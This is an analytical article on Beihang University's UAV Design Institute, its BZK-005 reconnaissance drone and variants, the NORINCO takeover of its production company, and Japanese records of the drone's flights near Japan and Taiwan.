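# Beihang University's UAV Design Institute and Its Military Drones

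## The institute, its company and its industrial partners

Beihang University's UAV Design Institute in Beijing develops unmanned aircraft, chiefly for the Chinese military. It has been called the Unmanned Systems Research Institute since June 2016. Its best-known aircraft is the BZK-005, a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone flown by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The defence publisher Janes, in *China fields EW‐equipped BZK‐005 UAV variants for long‐range ELINT operations* (2026), lists flights over the Taiwan Strait, the Bashi Channel south of Taiwan, the East China Sea, the Miyako Strait and the western Pacific. Those flights are the main reason foreign analysts are interested in the institute. The United States restricts exports to Beihang.

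The BZK-005 is a medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drone, a type that flies for many hours, mostly at lower altitudes than airliners. It is mainly used for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means monitoring an area with cameras, radar or radio receivers and sending the information to commanders.

Beihang University opened in 1952 as the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics. According to the university's *Introducing Beihang*, it was the first higher-education institution for aeronautics and astronautics in the People's Republic. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees much of the defence industry. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under that ministry with long-standing ties to arms makers.

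The main English-language source on the UAV Design Institute's dealings with the military and the factories is a May 2025 report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research body of the US Air Force. The report misspells the name of the UAV institute's dean, Wang Yingxun, and its founding dates for the institute differ from the university's own. These errors don't invalidate its account of who builds what, but they are a good reason to check its names and dates against Chinese pages where those exist.

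### From the first test flights to the 2016 renaming

Beihang began working on drones before the institute existed. In the second half of 1957 Wen Chuanyuan, a flight control specialist at the university, proposed a technical plan for a pilotless aircraft. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the university's president, Wu Guang, took the plan to Premier Zhou Enlai for approval, and work began on 29 June 1958 with several dozen teachers and technicians from the aircraft equipment department and some outside help.

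The team used an existing aircraft and engine, but had to build the systems to replace the onboard pilot. It adapted an autopilot, the AP-5, and added equipment for automatic take-off and landing, controls for engine speed and temperature, and a radio altimeter for low heights. A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft from a console, with one radio link carrying commands up and another carrying measurements down. To test the radio control safely, the engineers first used it to operate a Link trainer, a ground-based flight simulator.

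By 1 October 1958, preliminary test flights had largely covered automatic take-off, radio-controlled flight and radio-guided landing. At the full demonstration in February 1959, officials from the air force, the aviation authorities and the city of Beijing checked that nobody was aboard, and the aircraft was locked. It then took off automatically, flew a limited route and a range of manoeuvres under radio command, and landed automatically. The inspection suggests that the earlier flights had carried someone as a backup.

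Huanqiu's account is a tribute to Wen Chuanyuan, so its division of the credit deserves some caution, but it gives a specific sequence of events. Beihang University's *School of Automation Science and Electrical Engineering* supports the part about the department. It traces the school to the same aircraft equipment department and credits that department with China's first drone, which it calls "Beijing No. 5". Both accounts favour Beihang, but neither credits the UAV institute with the aircraft, because the institute did not yet exist.

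Sources give different dates for the institute's founding. A drone laboratory dates from 1962, and CASI gives both 1962 and 1964 as early dates. According to the university's page, *Institute of Unmanned Systems*, the institute was "officially established" on 4 December 1978 on the instructions of the Third Ministry of Machine-Building, which then ran the aircraft industry. Most likely, a working group came first and was formally chartered later, which would reconcile these dates.

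Beihang became a designer of military drones with the WZ-5, a project that came between the laboratory and the charter. In the 1960s the United States sent jet-powered reconnaissance drones over China, and Chinese forces shot some of them down. Beihang's engineers used them as the model for the WZ-5, which was also a jet-powered reconnaissance drone. A larger aircraft carried the WZ-5 up and released it in flight, and the drone then flew its route and came down by parachute. It needed no landing gear or runway of its own, but every sortie required a carrier aircraft and crew. The BZK-005 takes off on its own wheels, so it doesn't need a carrier aircraft.

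The next formal change came on 15 June 2016, when Beihang University "restructured" the institute under what it calls an implementation plan for institutional reform. The institute's Chinese name also changed. English versions of the new name vary even on Beihang's website, which uses "Institute of Unmanned Systems", "Institute of Unmanned System" and "Unmanned System Institute" for the same body.

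### From military requirement to delivered aircraft

A military drone from Beihang starts with the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons development under the Central Military Commission. Members of the institute's staff sit on the department's expert group, so people who design drones also advise the office that decides which drones the military needs. Their advice can help the PLA avoid asking for aircraft nobody can build, and the institute learns early what the PLA wants. Their membership alone doesn't show whether Beihang also gains an advantage over rival designers.

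The institute handles the next stage, design. A drone needs an airframe, an autopilot, radio links and software, and a large technical university has people who can work on each. Beihang says the institute drew on the university's strengths in aerospace science, control engineering, electronic information engineering and computer science.

Universities usually lack a production line, so the institute turned to Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft group, to manufacture its drones. AVIC's Harbin plant built the BZK-005, and an AVIC subsidiary in Guizhou, in south-west China, built the BZK-007.

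Beihang's own company, Beihang UAS Technology, later took over production. Its Chinese name, Beihang Tianyu Changying, includes the name usually given to the BZK-005, Changying or "Long Eagle". The transfer brought production closer to the designers and moved it away from AVIC, which sells its own drones, including the Wing Loong series.

The company, Beihang UAS, and the institute disagree about how they are related. Beihang UAS describes itself as the former UAV Design Institute. The institute says it only changed its name in 2016, which would mean that it continued as before and the company was created separately.

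Later sources suggest that the institute survived the reform rather than becoming a company. Beihang University's *Xiang Jinwu* (2016), a staff profile published six weeks after the reform, places its subject at the renamed institute, and visitors toured the institute on campus in September 2022. But "restructured" implies more than a change of name, and a reform plan suggests that something moved. The company may have taken over production, and perhaps some of the production staff, while research and design stayed at the university. This would fit both accounts, but it is a guess, because no published document describes such a division. Claims about "the institute" after 2016 therefore need checking, because a company brochure may present the institute's history as the company's own.

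### NORINCO takes control

In July 2023, China North Industries (NORINCO), a state arms group best known for tanks and artillery, took a majority stake in Beihang UAS under an agreement made that month.

| Owner of Beihang UAS after the July 2023 agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| NORINCO | 51% |
| Beihang's holding company | 23.5% |
| Others, mostly investment funds from the city of Taizhou | 25.5% |

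Beihang has given up control of the firm that makes its drones but has kept a substantial stake. NORINCO's 51% stake is enough for ordinary decisions. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major ones, such as a merger or a change to the articles of association, so if votes are proportional to shares, NORINCO needs support from other shareholders for those. Beihang's holding company has enough votes to provide that support, but not the more than one-third needed to block such a decision alone.

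Ten months earlier, on 16 September 2022, Beihang and NORINCO had signed a strategic cooperation agreement. Wen (2022) reported the speeches for the university's news service in *Beihang signs strategic cooperation agreement with Norinco Group*. NORINCO's chairman, Liu Shiquan, asked for joint work on "bottleneck problems in key areas", more basic research, and the "transfer and transformation of scientific and technological achievements", which is standard Chinese policy language for turning laboratory results into products. Zhao Changlu, the university's Communist Party secretary, promised that Beihang would "precisely meet the development needs of the Group". Beihang's president, Wang Yunpeng, spoke of a new model for collaboration between industry, universities and research, and of self-reliance in science and technology.

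The speeches at the signing ceremony do not mention Beihang UAS or a purchase of shares. Wen reported that NORINCO's delegation visited Beihang's drone institute before the signing, along with a centre for micro- and nanotechnology and an institute for reliability engineering. So the group was looking at Beihang's drones well before it bought into Beihang UAS, though it was also interested in the university's other work.

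The deal makes commercial sense for both sides. NORINCO sells arms abroad and markets an export version of the BZK-005 under its own brand, Sky Saker. Owning the manufacturer gives it a say in what the factory builds and for whom. Beihang gets a partner with a sales network and money for production, both of which are scarce at a university. This is an inference from the two sides' positions; their public statements are far more general.

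### Who designed the BZK-005

Western reference works often file the BZK-005 under Harbin, and some name the Harbin plant as both designer and manufacturer. Others name Beihang, or the two together:

| Source | Credit for the BZK-005 |
|---|---|
| Shephard Media's *UAVs cruise Tiananmen Square* | Harbin, as manufacturer |
| Mitchell Institute's *BZK-005 Technical Data* | Harbin and Beihang, both as "contractors" |
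| Janes | "Beihang BZK-005" |
| CASI | Beihang's institute for the design, Harbin for manufacture |

Much of the conflict disappears when design is distinguished from manufacture. In its report on a military parade in Beijing, the trade publisher Shephard Media wrote only that Harbin manufactured the aircraft, which CASI also says. The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, used a word that could mean either design or manufacture. The remaining disagreement is with the entries that also name Harbin as the designer, which a simple mistake would explain. Aircraft commonly carry the name of the factory that builds them, and large aircraft plants often design their own products, so a writer who knows that Harbin built the BZK-005 may well assume that Harbin also designed it.

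The parade report is a weak source for details. It classes the BZK-005 as a high-altitude drone but gives it a ceiling of 8,000 metres, which fits the medium-altitude class in which Janes and the Mitchell Institute place it.

The company's name is further evidence that Beihang designed the aircraft. The university's firm is called Changying and took over production of the university's drones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the aircraft was Harbin's from the start. The evidence clearly favors a Beihang design built at Harbin. Harbin's engineers probably changed something between prototype and production, as factories nearly always do, but a credit line in a reference book cannot show how much.

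### The chief designer and the unnamed prize-winner

The institute's chief designer is Xiang Jinwu, born in 1964, a professor in Beihang's school of aeronautics who researches the design of aircraft and whole drone systems. A profile published by Beihang University in July 2016 also lists Xiang as director of a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology key laboratory for intelligent unmanned aircraft. The profile doesn't name any aircraft, but it credits Xiang with 54 Chinese invention patents, more than 210 papers and 28 doctoral students.

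Such reticence is normal for military work at Beihang. For example, on 8 January 2018 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave a first prize of the National Science and Technology Progress Award to a project that Beihang lists as three asterisks followed by the Chinese words for "unmanned reconnaissance aircraft system". The entry places Beihang first among the institutions involved and gives the number of participants as 15, but it includes no names or model number.

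The entry doesn't establish that the asterisks stand for the BZK-005, the institute's most famous reconnaissance drone. The BZK-005 had been in service for some years by the date of the prize; the Mitchell Institute puts its initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use an aircraft, in 2010. A prize can come long after the first deliveries, so the BZK-005 remains a candidate, as do the BZK-007 and any later aircraft or improved version that Beihang has kept out of public view.

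Counting prizes does not help much to identify the unnamed system either. Beihang University credits the institute with two drone systems that won the national first prize "twice", but does not name the systems or give the dates. Xiang's profile also lists two national first prizes, without tying either to a drone. If the profile's text dates from July 2016, both prizes came before the January 2018 award, so the unnamed system either won Xiang a third prize or was the work of a team that did not include Xiang. If the university updated the page later without changing the date, the 2018 prize could be one of the two.

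## The BZK-005 and the Changying family of drones

The BZK-005 is a slow, long-winged aircraft. Its export model, the BZK-005E, is 10.05 metres long, has an 18-metre wingspan and usually cruises at 130 to 180 km/h. These are the manufacturer's figures, from a 2018 Jane's report that also appears on UAS Vision as *China's Beihang Readies BZK-005E for Export*.

### Airframe

A piston engine at the rear of the fuselage turns a three-bladed propeller that pushes the aircraft. The propeller leaves no room for a conventional tail, so two slim booms run back from the wings on either side of it and hold the tail surfaces. The booms add some weight and drag, but the rear engine leaves the whole nose free for equipment, and no propeller blocks the view of a camera or radar there. At these speeds, a piston engine also burns far less fuel than a jet would for the same thrust.

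The wing is long and narrow because spreading the lift over a longer span reduces the energy lost to the swirling air that a wing leaves behind, mostly at its tips. In *A review of key technologies for long-endurance unmanned aerial vehicle* (2020), Xiang Jinwu, who is the institute's chief designer, and Li list the aerodynamic needs of this class of aircraft as high lift, a high ratio of lift to drag, and a gentle stall. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. These drones fly slowly to save fuel, which brings them close to stalling, so a wing that loses its lift gradually gives the autopilot time to react.

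The BZK-005E's carbon-fibre airframe is light and strong, but such a long, light wing bends a good deal in flight. The bending changes the lift, which bends the wing again. Xiang and Li count this among the urgent technical problems of the class. Their remedies include aeroelastic tailoring, in which engineers lay the fibres at angles that make a bending wing twist in a harmless direction, and active control, in which the flight computer moves the control surfaces to damp the motion. *Recent advance in high-aspect-ratio composite wing* (2017), an earlier review by Xiang and Li, adds that engineers have to analyse these wings quite differently from ordinary ones. Both reviews cover the class as a whole, so they explain the choice of wing but don't show which methods the designers used on the BZK-005.

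The drone's most conspicuous feature is a large bulge on top of the nose. Shephard Media's parade report says the bulge holds a satellite antenna, while the defence news site Army Recognition says it probably does. Jane's also describes the export model as having a satellite antenna under a fairing on the upper fuselage. The drone needs one because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves. Even at 7,500 metres, the export model's ceiling, the drone is below a ground station's horizon once it is more than about 360 km away. Beyond that distance, commands and pictures need a relay, and a satellite link gives the BZK-005E an operating radius of more than 2,000 km.

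Chinese Military Aviation, a detailed enthusiast blog, also says the composite materials make the drone harder to detect by radar. This effect is easy to overstate, because carbon fibre reflects radar waves fairly well, as do a propeller and anything hanging under the wings.

### Automatic flight and remote control

The TYW-1, an armed relative of the BZK-005, has both direct radio and satellite control, according to a 2017 Jane's report in UAS Vision's *China’s Beihang Unmanned Aircraft System Technology unveils TYW-1 strike-capable UAV*. The BZK-005's dome suggests that it has both links too.

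Less evidence is available on automatic flight. Defense Mirror's *China Displays Armed Version of BZK-005E Reconnaissance Drone at Army 2022* (2022) reported that Beihang UAS advertises a "highly autonomous flight control system" on the BZK-005E. On a drone that patrols for many hours, this most plausibly means an autopilot that holds height and course, follows a programmed route and perhaps takes off and lands by itself. Beihang's first drone already did this in 1959. The phrase is not evidence that the BZK-005's software picks out targets or plans its own missions. In 2020, Xiang and Li still listed greater intelligence as a future direction for long-endurance drones.

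### How long it can stay up

For a propeller aircraft in steady, level flight, the standard formula for endurance is

$$E = \frac{\eta}{c}\,\frac{C_L^{1.5}}{C_D}\,\sqrt{2\rho S}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{W_1}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{W_0}}\right)$$

- E is the endurance.
- η is the propeller's efficiency, the share of engine power that it turns into useful work on the aircraft.
- c is the weight of fuel the engine burns per unit of power and time.
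- C_L and C_D are the lift and drag coefficients, which measure how much lift and drag the aircraft produces for its wing area, its speed and the density of the air.
- ρ is the density of the air.
- S is the wing area.
- W₀ is the weight at take-off, and W₁ is the weight once the fuel is gone.

The formula applies to an aircraft that flies at a constant altitude and slows down as it gets lighter. It shows why high lift matters so much to a designer like Xiang. A 10% gain in the lift coefficient with no extra drag lengthens the flight by about 15%, while a 10% cut in drag lengthens it by about 11%.

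The two weights in the bracket explain what a heavy payload costs. As an illustration, take a drone that weighs 1,500 kg at take-off, including 500 kg of fuel. (These are round numbers, because the manufacturer's published figures don't include a fuel load.) Now replace half of the fuel with 250 kg of sensors or weapons. The take-off weight stays the same, but the endurance falls to

$$\frac{1/\sqrt{1250}-1/\sqrt{1500}}{1/\sqrt{1000}-1/\sqrt{1500}} \approx 0.42$$

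or about 42% of what it was. The loss is more than half because the missing fuel is the fuel the drone would have burned last, when it was lightest and needed the least power. A drone that could fly for 40 hours on the full load would manage about 17.

Beihang UAS quotes an endurance of 40 hours for the BZK-005E when it carries only a camera turret under the nose. It also quotes a payload of 370 kg, but the drone is unlikely to achieve both on the same flight.

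The drone also spends much of a long flight travelling to and from its patrol area. If it flies at 170 km/h to an orbit 1,000 km from its base, the round trip takes nearly 12 of the 40 hours and leaves about 28 on station. This best case assumes no wind and no fuel reserve. A steady 50 km/h wind along the route would add about an hour to the round trip, since the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it.

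### Conflicting figures

Published take-off weights range from 1,200 to 2,500 kg. The most recent are in *Advanced weapon systems make debut* (Zhao, 2025), a report on a NORINCO display in Inner Mongolia.

| Source | Aircraft | Maximum take-off weight | Payload | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Institute | BZK-005 | 1,200 kg | – | – |
| UAS Vision, 2017 | BZK-005 | 1,250 kg | – | – |
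| Chinese Military Aviation | BZK-005 | 1,500 kg | 370 kg | 40 hours |
| UAS Vision, 2018 | BZK-005E | 1,500 kg | 370 kg | 40 hours |
| Zhao | BZK-005E | 1,500 kg | 370 kg | – |
| Defense Mirror | BZK-005E | 2,500 kg | 370 kg | 40 hours |

The reported weights vary mostly because sources confuse the original with the export model. The original weighs 1,200 or 1,250 kg, a difference that rounding could explain, and the export model weighs 1,500 kg. Shephard Media gave the original's payload as 150 kg, and Janes' *China showcases SAR-equipped BZK-005 UAV in military led firefighting operation* puts the export model's at more than twice the domestic model's. The blog's entry for the original repeats the export model's figures, perhaps because its author took them from the sales material or because the PLA's newer aircraft have become heavier.

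The 2,500 kg figure is almost certainly a typing error for 1,500. Defense Mirror's other numbers, including the length of 10.05 metres and the top speed of 210 km/h, match the manufacturer's, and an extra tonne would very likely have changed at least one of them.

The drone's range is less clear. *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry* (Hsu, Murray and colleagues, 2013), a paper by the staff of a US government commission, lists a maximum range of 2,400, with no unit, and an endurance of 40 hours. The Mitchell Institute gives a range of 1,296 nautical miles, which equals 2,400 km. But a drone that flies for 40 hours at 170 km/h covers 6,800 km. The range and endurance figures could both be right if 2,400 km is how far from base the drone can operate. The round trip would take about 28 hours, leaving 12 for the mission. The distance is also close to the radius that Jane's gives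 for the export model. Neither the paper nor the Mitchell Institute explains its range figure, so this is only the simplest explanation.

### The baseline aircraft and the B

According to the 2017 Jane's report, the BZK-005 first appeared in public on a poster at the 2004 Zhuhai air show. Other accounts treat a promotional video from two years later as its debut. Janes estimates that the air force acquired the type in 2007 and dates its navy service from 2009. The original version carries daylight and infrared cameras in a turret under the nose.

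Outside observers, mostly Chinese enthusiasts, assigned several of the letters used for later versions, and Janes treats the B and D as tentative. The BZK-005B, which Janes dates to 2017 at the latest, has a larger fairing under the nose. In November 2017 Beihang UAS displayed an aircraft with new equipment in the same place, and Janes could not tell whether it was a radar, a radio relay or a receiver for radar signals.

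Later images from the PLA showed an air force BZK-005 with a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) in its nose. The camera turret had moved back to the belly. A SAR sends out pulses as the aircraft moves and combines the echoes it receives along its path, as if they had reached one very long antenna. This produces a detailed image of the surface, even at night or through cloud.

The air force had sent that drone to a wildfire in Shaanxi province, where thick smoke hid the ground. Its data helped commanders find hot spots and place a firebreak 4 km long and 50 metres wide. The infrared camera must have found the hot spots, because radar does not measure temperature. The radar could have mapped the terrain under the smoke.

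### Armed and export versions

In 2013, Hsu and colleagues saw no sign that China planned to arm the BZK-005, though they judged it big enough to carry weapons. An armed version, the BZK-005C, appeared in November 2018. According to Chinese Military Aviation, it has a pair of pylons under its wings and can carry up to 300 kg of weapons.

By then Beihang UAS already had its own armed drone to sell. Defense Mirror's *Beijing University Promoted Firm Develops Missile-carrying Drone* (2017) reported in April that the TYW-1 would fly that September and that the company would offer it in Asia and the Middle East. The company unveiled it on 13 November at its new factory in Taizhou. The TYW-1 has four pylons. It is 20 cm shorter than the BZK-005E, but its wingspan, take-off weight, payload, ceiling and endurance all match the figures the company later quoted for that drone. The two are very probably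 the same basic airframe with different equipment.

Chinese media also reported that the TYW-1's camera could read a licence plate 50 km away, which is hard to believe. Reading a plate requires separating details roughly 2 cm apart. Because of diffraction, doing this at 50 km would take a lens about 1.7 metres across, far too big for a turret on this drone. A 17 cm lens would be enough at 5 km, so the reported distance may contain an extra zero.

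Yicai Global's *China Changying Xinzhi to Launch New Combat Drone at Zhuhai Airshow* (September 2018) mentioned a second, unnamed Beihang UAS drone that had passed missile and bomb tests in north-western China. The TYW-1 is the most likely candidate, but the BZK-005C would also fit the date.

The BZK-005E debuted at the Zhuhai show that November. Buyers can choose cameras, a SAR, radio relay equipment or receivers for radar signals. A scale model at a Moscow arms fair in August 2022 carried four missiles, and an armed E differs little on paper from a TYW-1. The letter E does not reliably indicate a foreign owner. Janes' *China deploys UAVs near Taiwan, Japan* (2022) identified a PLA drone in a Japanese photograph as a BZK-005E, so the PLA may have adopted the newer airframe.

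### Versions for electronic intelligence

The remaining two versions collect electronic intelligence (ELINT) by detecting radar transmissions, measuring the signals and locating their sources. Japan's defence ministry photographed the first, the BZK-005D, flying near Japan in August 2024. Janes called it previously unknown, but Chinese Military Aviation had already described an image of it in January. Janes found the second version, which has two pods, in state television footage from September 2025. The broadcaster reported that it was in navy service.

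In May 2026 Akhil Kadidal's analysis for Janes compared such images with Chinese manufacturers' literature. The images establish less than the conclusions that Janes drew from them:

| Version | Visible in images | Inferred by Janes |
|---|---|---|
| BZK-005B | Modified fairing under the nose | A SAR inside on several aircraft; possibly electronic warfare equipment on others |
| BZK-005D | One pod under the fuselage and seven blade antennas | The pod resembles the KZ100, an ELINT pod; the blades locate radio transmitters from about 25 MHz to 2 GHz |
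| Two-pod version | Slimmer pods under the wings, with the same seven blades | Two pods reduce interference between systems and give more accurate bearings |

The performance figures come from the companies that make the equipment, rather than from the images. The KZ100's maker, a state electronics institute in south-west China, says the KZ100 covers the L to Ku bands, roughly 1 to 18 GHz, where most military radars work. ELINC, a Beijing company, says the B's nose fairing can hold its ARW9103, which can locate radars, warn of them and jam them. Janes thinks the PLA probably fits this equipment, but has not shown it inside an aircraft.

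ELINC lists the ARW9103's range in warning mode as 1.2 times that of the radar it detects. This is physically plausible because a radar's pulse has to travel out and return as a faint echo, while the drone only needs to receive the outgoing pulse. The jammer can cover a band with noise or send back false echoes, but its effective radiated power is only 20 watts, so it looks more suited to protecting the drone than to jamming radars over a wide area.

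Radio Free Asia's *New Chinese reconnaissance drone spotted near Taiwan* (2024) reported concern in Taiwan that the D version might disrupt military radio communications. The equipment Janes describes on that version gives little support for this concern, because the pod and the blades are both for receiving. Even the jammer that the B version may carry works from 2 to 18 GHz, above the frequencies of most tactical radios.

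### Finding a radar from phase difference

A radar wave usually reaches one antenna in an array slightly before the next. By comparing how far through its cycle the wave is at each antenna, a receiver can work out the direction it came from. For two antennas, the phase difference is

$$\Delta\phi = 360^\circ \times \frac{d\,\sin\theta}{\lambda}$$

where d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength, and θ is the radar's angle from a line at right angles to the pair. Suppose a radar transmits at 3 GHz, which gives a wavelength of 10 cm, and the antennas are 5 cm apart. A phase difference of 90°, a quarter of a cycle, means that the wave travelled an extra 2.5 cm to the farther antenna. That is half the spacing, and the angle whose sine is one half is 30°, so the radar is 30° off the line.

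Antennas spaced farther apart measure direction more precisely, because a small change in direction produces a larger phase shift. But once they are more than half a wavelength apart, several directions can give the same phase difference. Designers solve this by combining close pairs with wide ones, which is a good reason to fit seven blades instead of two. Pods under separate wings would allow even wider spacing, but if the system compares phase between the pods, it also has to correct for wing bending, which moves them.

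A single bearing gives only a line on the map, so the drone takes more bearings as it flies, and the radar should lie where the lines cross. ELINC gives the ARW9103's location error as a circular error probable of 3% of range, meaning that half of the estimates fall within that distance of the true position. At 300 km, this is 9 km. Such a fix could direct another aircraft or a SAR towards the right stretch of sea, but it is too coarse to guide a missile that cannot find the target itself. A warship at 30 knots would also cover 9 km in about ten minutes.

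### What "Changying" names

Janes, the Mitchell Institute and the 2018 Jane's report all give Changying, or Long Eagle, as another name for the BZK-005. An article on the online encyclopedia Encyclopedia.pub instead uses the name for a jet-powered high-altitude long-endurance (HALE) drone, a type that flies above most weather and airliners. According to the article, Beihang's institute began the Long Eagle programme in 2000 under Xiang Jinwu, the government confirmed it in 2008, and it ended in 2011. The article compares the drone's appearance to that of the American Global Hawk but gives no dimensions or performance figures.

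The institute, the chief designer and the early dates would all fit the BZK-005. Its bulging nose looks like a Global Hawk's, and Shephard Media and Army Recognition have called it a high-altitude aircraft. A writer who knew the name and had seen a poor picture could easily have assumed it had a jet engine. A separate jet project may have existed, but an encyclopedia entry without specifications is weak evidence for it. The name almost certainly belongs to the piston-engined drone.

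The Changying name has since been used for a much larger aircraft, the Changying-8, a twin-turboprop cargo drone that first flew in Zhengzhou on 31 March 2026. It has a take-off weight of 7 tonnes, half of which can be cargo. The Nation Thailand's *China's most powerful cargo drone completes maiden flight test* (2026) names the developer as Norinco UAS and the chief designer as Geng Jianzhong. Wei's *China tests ‘world’s heaviest cargo drone’ suited to high-altitude and island operations* names the developer as Beijing Northern Changying UAV Technology, a NORINCO affiliate.

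That company may be Beihang UAS under a new name, since NORINCO now controls Beihang UAS and "Northern" is part of the group's Chinese name. Beihang UAS had also planned a twin-engined cargo drone of about half the weight, with test flights due in 2020. But neither report on the Changying-8 mentions Beihang, and a shared name isn't enough evidence to credit the university with the design.

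## How the PLA uses the BZK-005 and how outsiders track it

The BZK-005 lets the PLA watch the seas around Japan and Taiwan for many hours at a time. It can follow ships, and the ELINT versions can record radar signals from ships, aircraft and coastal stations. China says little about individual flights, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from Japan, which sends fighters to meet the drones and publishes photographs of them.

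### Why the drone flies high

Each type of radar has its own frequencies and pulse patterns, so the PLA can use recordings made in peacetime to recognise types of warship and prepare to jam their radars. A patrol may also prompt some of the signals it is there to collect, since the defenders have to track the drone by radar and may send up fighters with radars of their own.

The horizon that cuts off the drone's direct radio link also hides distant radars from it, and it moves farther away as the drone climbs. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With the distance in kilometres and the heights in metres, a drone and a radar can be in line of sight up to a distance of

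$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$$

where h₁ is the height of the drone and h₂ the height of the radar. For a drone at 8,000 metres and a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea, the result is 4.12 × (89.4 + 4.5), or about 390 km. At 1,000 metres the drone would have to come within about 150 km. Kawakami (2025), in *中国軍用無人航空機の現状と今後の見積り*, a set of slides on Chinese military drones for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, gives 8,000 metres as the BZK-005's operating height. A circle with a radius of 390 km covers more sea than the whole land area of Japan.

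This distance is an upper limit. The ship's radar has to be transmitting, and a captain who wants to stay hidden can switch it off. The drone's receiver also has to be sensitive enough to pick up the signal.

The drone can therefore collect a great deal of intelligence without entering foreign airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. The Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island, is one of the main routes from the East China Sea to the Pacific. A drone flying at 8,000 metres over the middle of the strait has line of sight to coastal radars on both islands and to ships passing through. The Bashi Channel is the equivalent route south of Taiwan.

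Estimates of how long the drone can stay there depend on the endurance assumed. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2013) assumed 20 hours and an 830 km flight from the Chinese mainland to Okinawa, and concluded that a BZK-005 could patrol for about eight hours. Most later sources give an endurance of 40 hours, which would leave about 30 hours for patrol on the same trip if no fuel were kept in reserve.

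### Flights that Japan has reported

When Japanese radar operators detect an unknown aircraft approaching, the air force may scramble fighters, or launch them at short notice, to identify it. The Joint Staff, the defence ministry's operational headquarters, publishes a map of the route and often a photograph if it considers the flight unusual.

A clear photograph is the best evidence available because it shows the type of drone and sometimes its equipment, as with the BZK-005D. The map shows where the drone went, but not its height or what it recorded. The timing can also be vague. In *Chinese aircraft activity around Japan’s Southwest* (2025), the ministry gave the time of a flight on 30 June only as "From A.M. to P.M."

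The main dated flights with a named type are:

| Date | Route | Other aircraft reported that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2013 | Near the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands | – |
| 10 April 2018 | East China Sea | – |
| 4 August 2022 | Miyako Strait to south of the Sakishima islands and back | TB-001 and at least one other drone |
| 28 August 2023 | Between Yonaguni and Taiwan, then towards the Bashi Channel | – |
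| 9 August 2024 | Miyako Strait to the Pacific and back | – |
| 28 October 2024 | Miyako Strait to the Pacific and back | Two Y-9s |
| 26 February 2025 | Miyako Strait, then north to the sea off Amami Oshima | GJ-2 |
| 30 June 2025 | Miyako Strait to the Pacific and back | Y-9 |

The TB-001 and GJ-2 are larger Chinese drones that can carry weapons. The Y-9 is a crewed propeller aircraft with versions for maritime patrol and intelligence gathering. Janes and The Atlas News (2023) reported the 2022 and August 2023 flights, respectively, from ministry announcements. The ministry's own releases cover the other flights after 2013.

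The 2013 drone, which flew near the Senkaku Islands, was probably a BZK-005. Japan administers the islands, and China claims them as the Diaoyu Islands. Japan did not identify the drone at first. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Japan's defence ministry did not know its origin, and an official quoted by Space War knew only that it had come from the north-west and flown back that way. StrategyPage later identified it as a BZK-005 without explaining how, but Japan had released a photograph, and the BZK-005's twin booms and domed nose are distinctive.

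China's response is good evidence that the drone was Chinese. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, initially said "I am not aware of the situation." According to The Base Leg (2013), an aviation blog, the defence ministry then described the drone flight and a bomber flight a day earlier as a "routine task" that was "not aimed at any country", and cited China's freedom of overflight. The ministry was right that any country's aircraft may fly in international airspace, but calling the flight a "routine task" doesn't explain what the drone was there to do.

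### More drones, fewer names

Japan listed more Chinese drones in the year to March 2025 than in the previous ten years combined. Takahashi (2025), in *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 704 Times in FY2024*, put the total from September 2013 to March 2024 at 26. The ministry's next two annual reports on scrambles, *２０２４年度（令和６年度）緊急発進実施状況について* (2025) and *２０２５年度（令和７年度）緊急発進実施状況について* (2026), list every flight that it made public. Counting the entries gives these totals, which include drones that the ministry only presumed to be Chinese:

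| Year | All drones | BZK-005 | TB-001 | Other named types | No type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The Diplomat's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 30 Times Against Chinese Military Drones in FY2024* (2025) gives 30 as the number of scrambles. Japan's defense ministry counted 23 occasions in FY2024, so 30 is the number of drones.

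These figures are minimums for the BZK-005. Over the two years, 34 drones flew between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, and the ministry did not name the type of any of them. Some were very likely BZK-005s, since Japan identified one on that route in August 2023. Kawakami notes that cases without an identified type are increasing, and that existing radars have trouble with small, slow drones and leave gaps at low altitude. News reports can hide this uncertainty. Defence Blog's *Japan scrambles jets to intercept Chinese spy drone* covered a flight on 24 November 2025 for which Japan had given no model, altitude or mission.

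The whole fall from 30 drones to 20 came on routes other than the one between Yonaguni and Taiwan, where 17 drones flew in each year. The count on the other routes, where Japan usually names the type, fell from 13 to three. Either fewer drones flew on those routes or Japan publicised fewer of them.

The timing of drone flights on the Yonaguni route also changed. *２０２５年度上半期までの緊急発進実施状況について* (2025), the ministry's half-year report, said that drones were using the route more often than a year earlier. The ministry listed 15 from April to September 2025, against eight in the same months of 2024. It listed only two on the route in the next six months, and no drones at all from December 2025 to March 2026.

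More recent figures don't show whether the BZK-005 has become more active. The ministry's *月間緊急発進状況* (2026) lists 190 scrambles against Chinese aircraft from April to July 2026 but doesn't separate drones from crewed aircraft. The ministry's *Chinese aircraft activity around Japan* (June 2026) and an August release with the same title each report one drone, a TB-001 that flew on the same day as a Y-9.

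### Flying with other aircraft

Until August 2021, most of the Chinese drones that Japan encountered were BZK-005s, according to Janes. Japan saw its first TB-001 that month, and in the two years to March 2026 it named the TB-001 six times and the BZK-005 four times.

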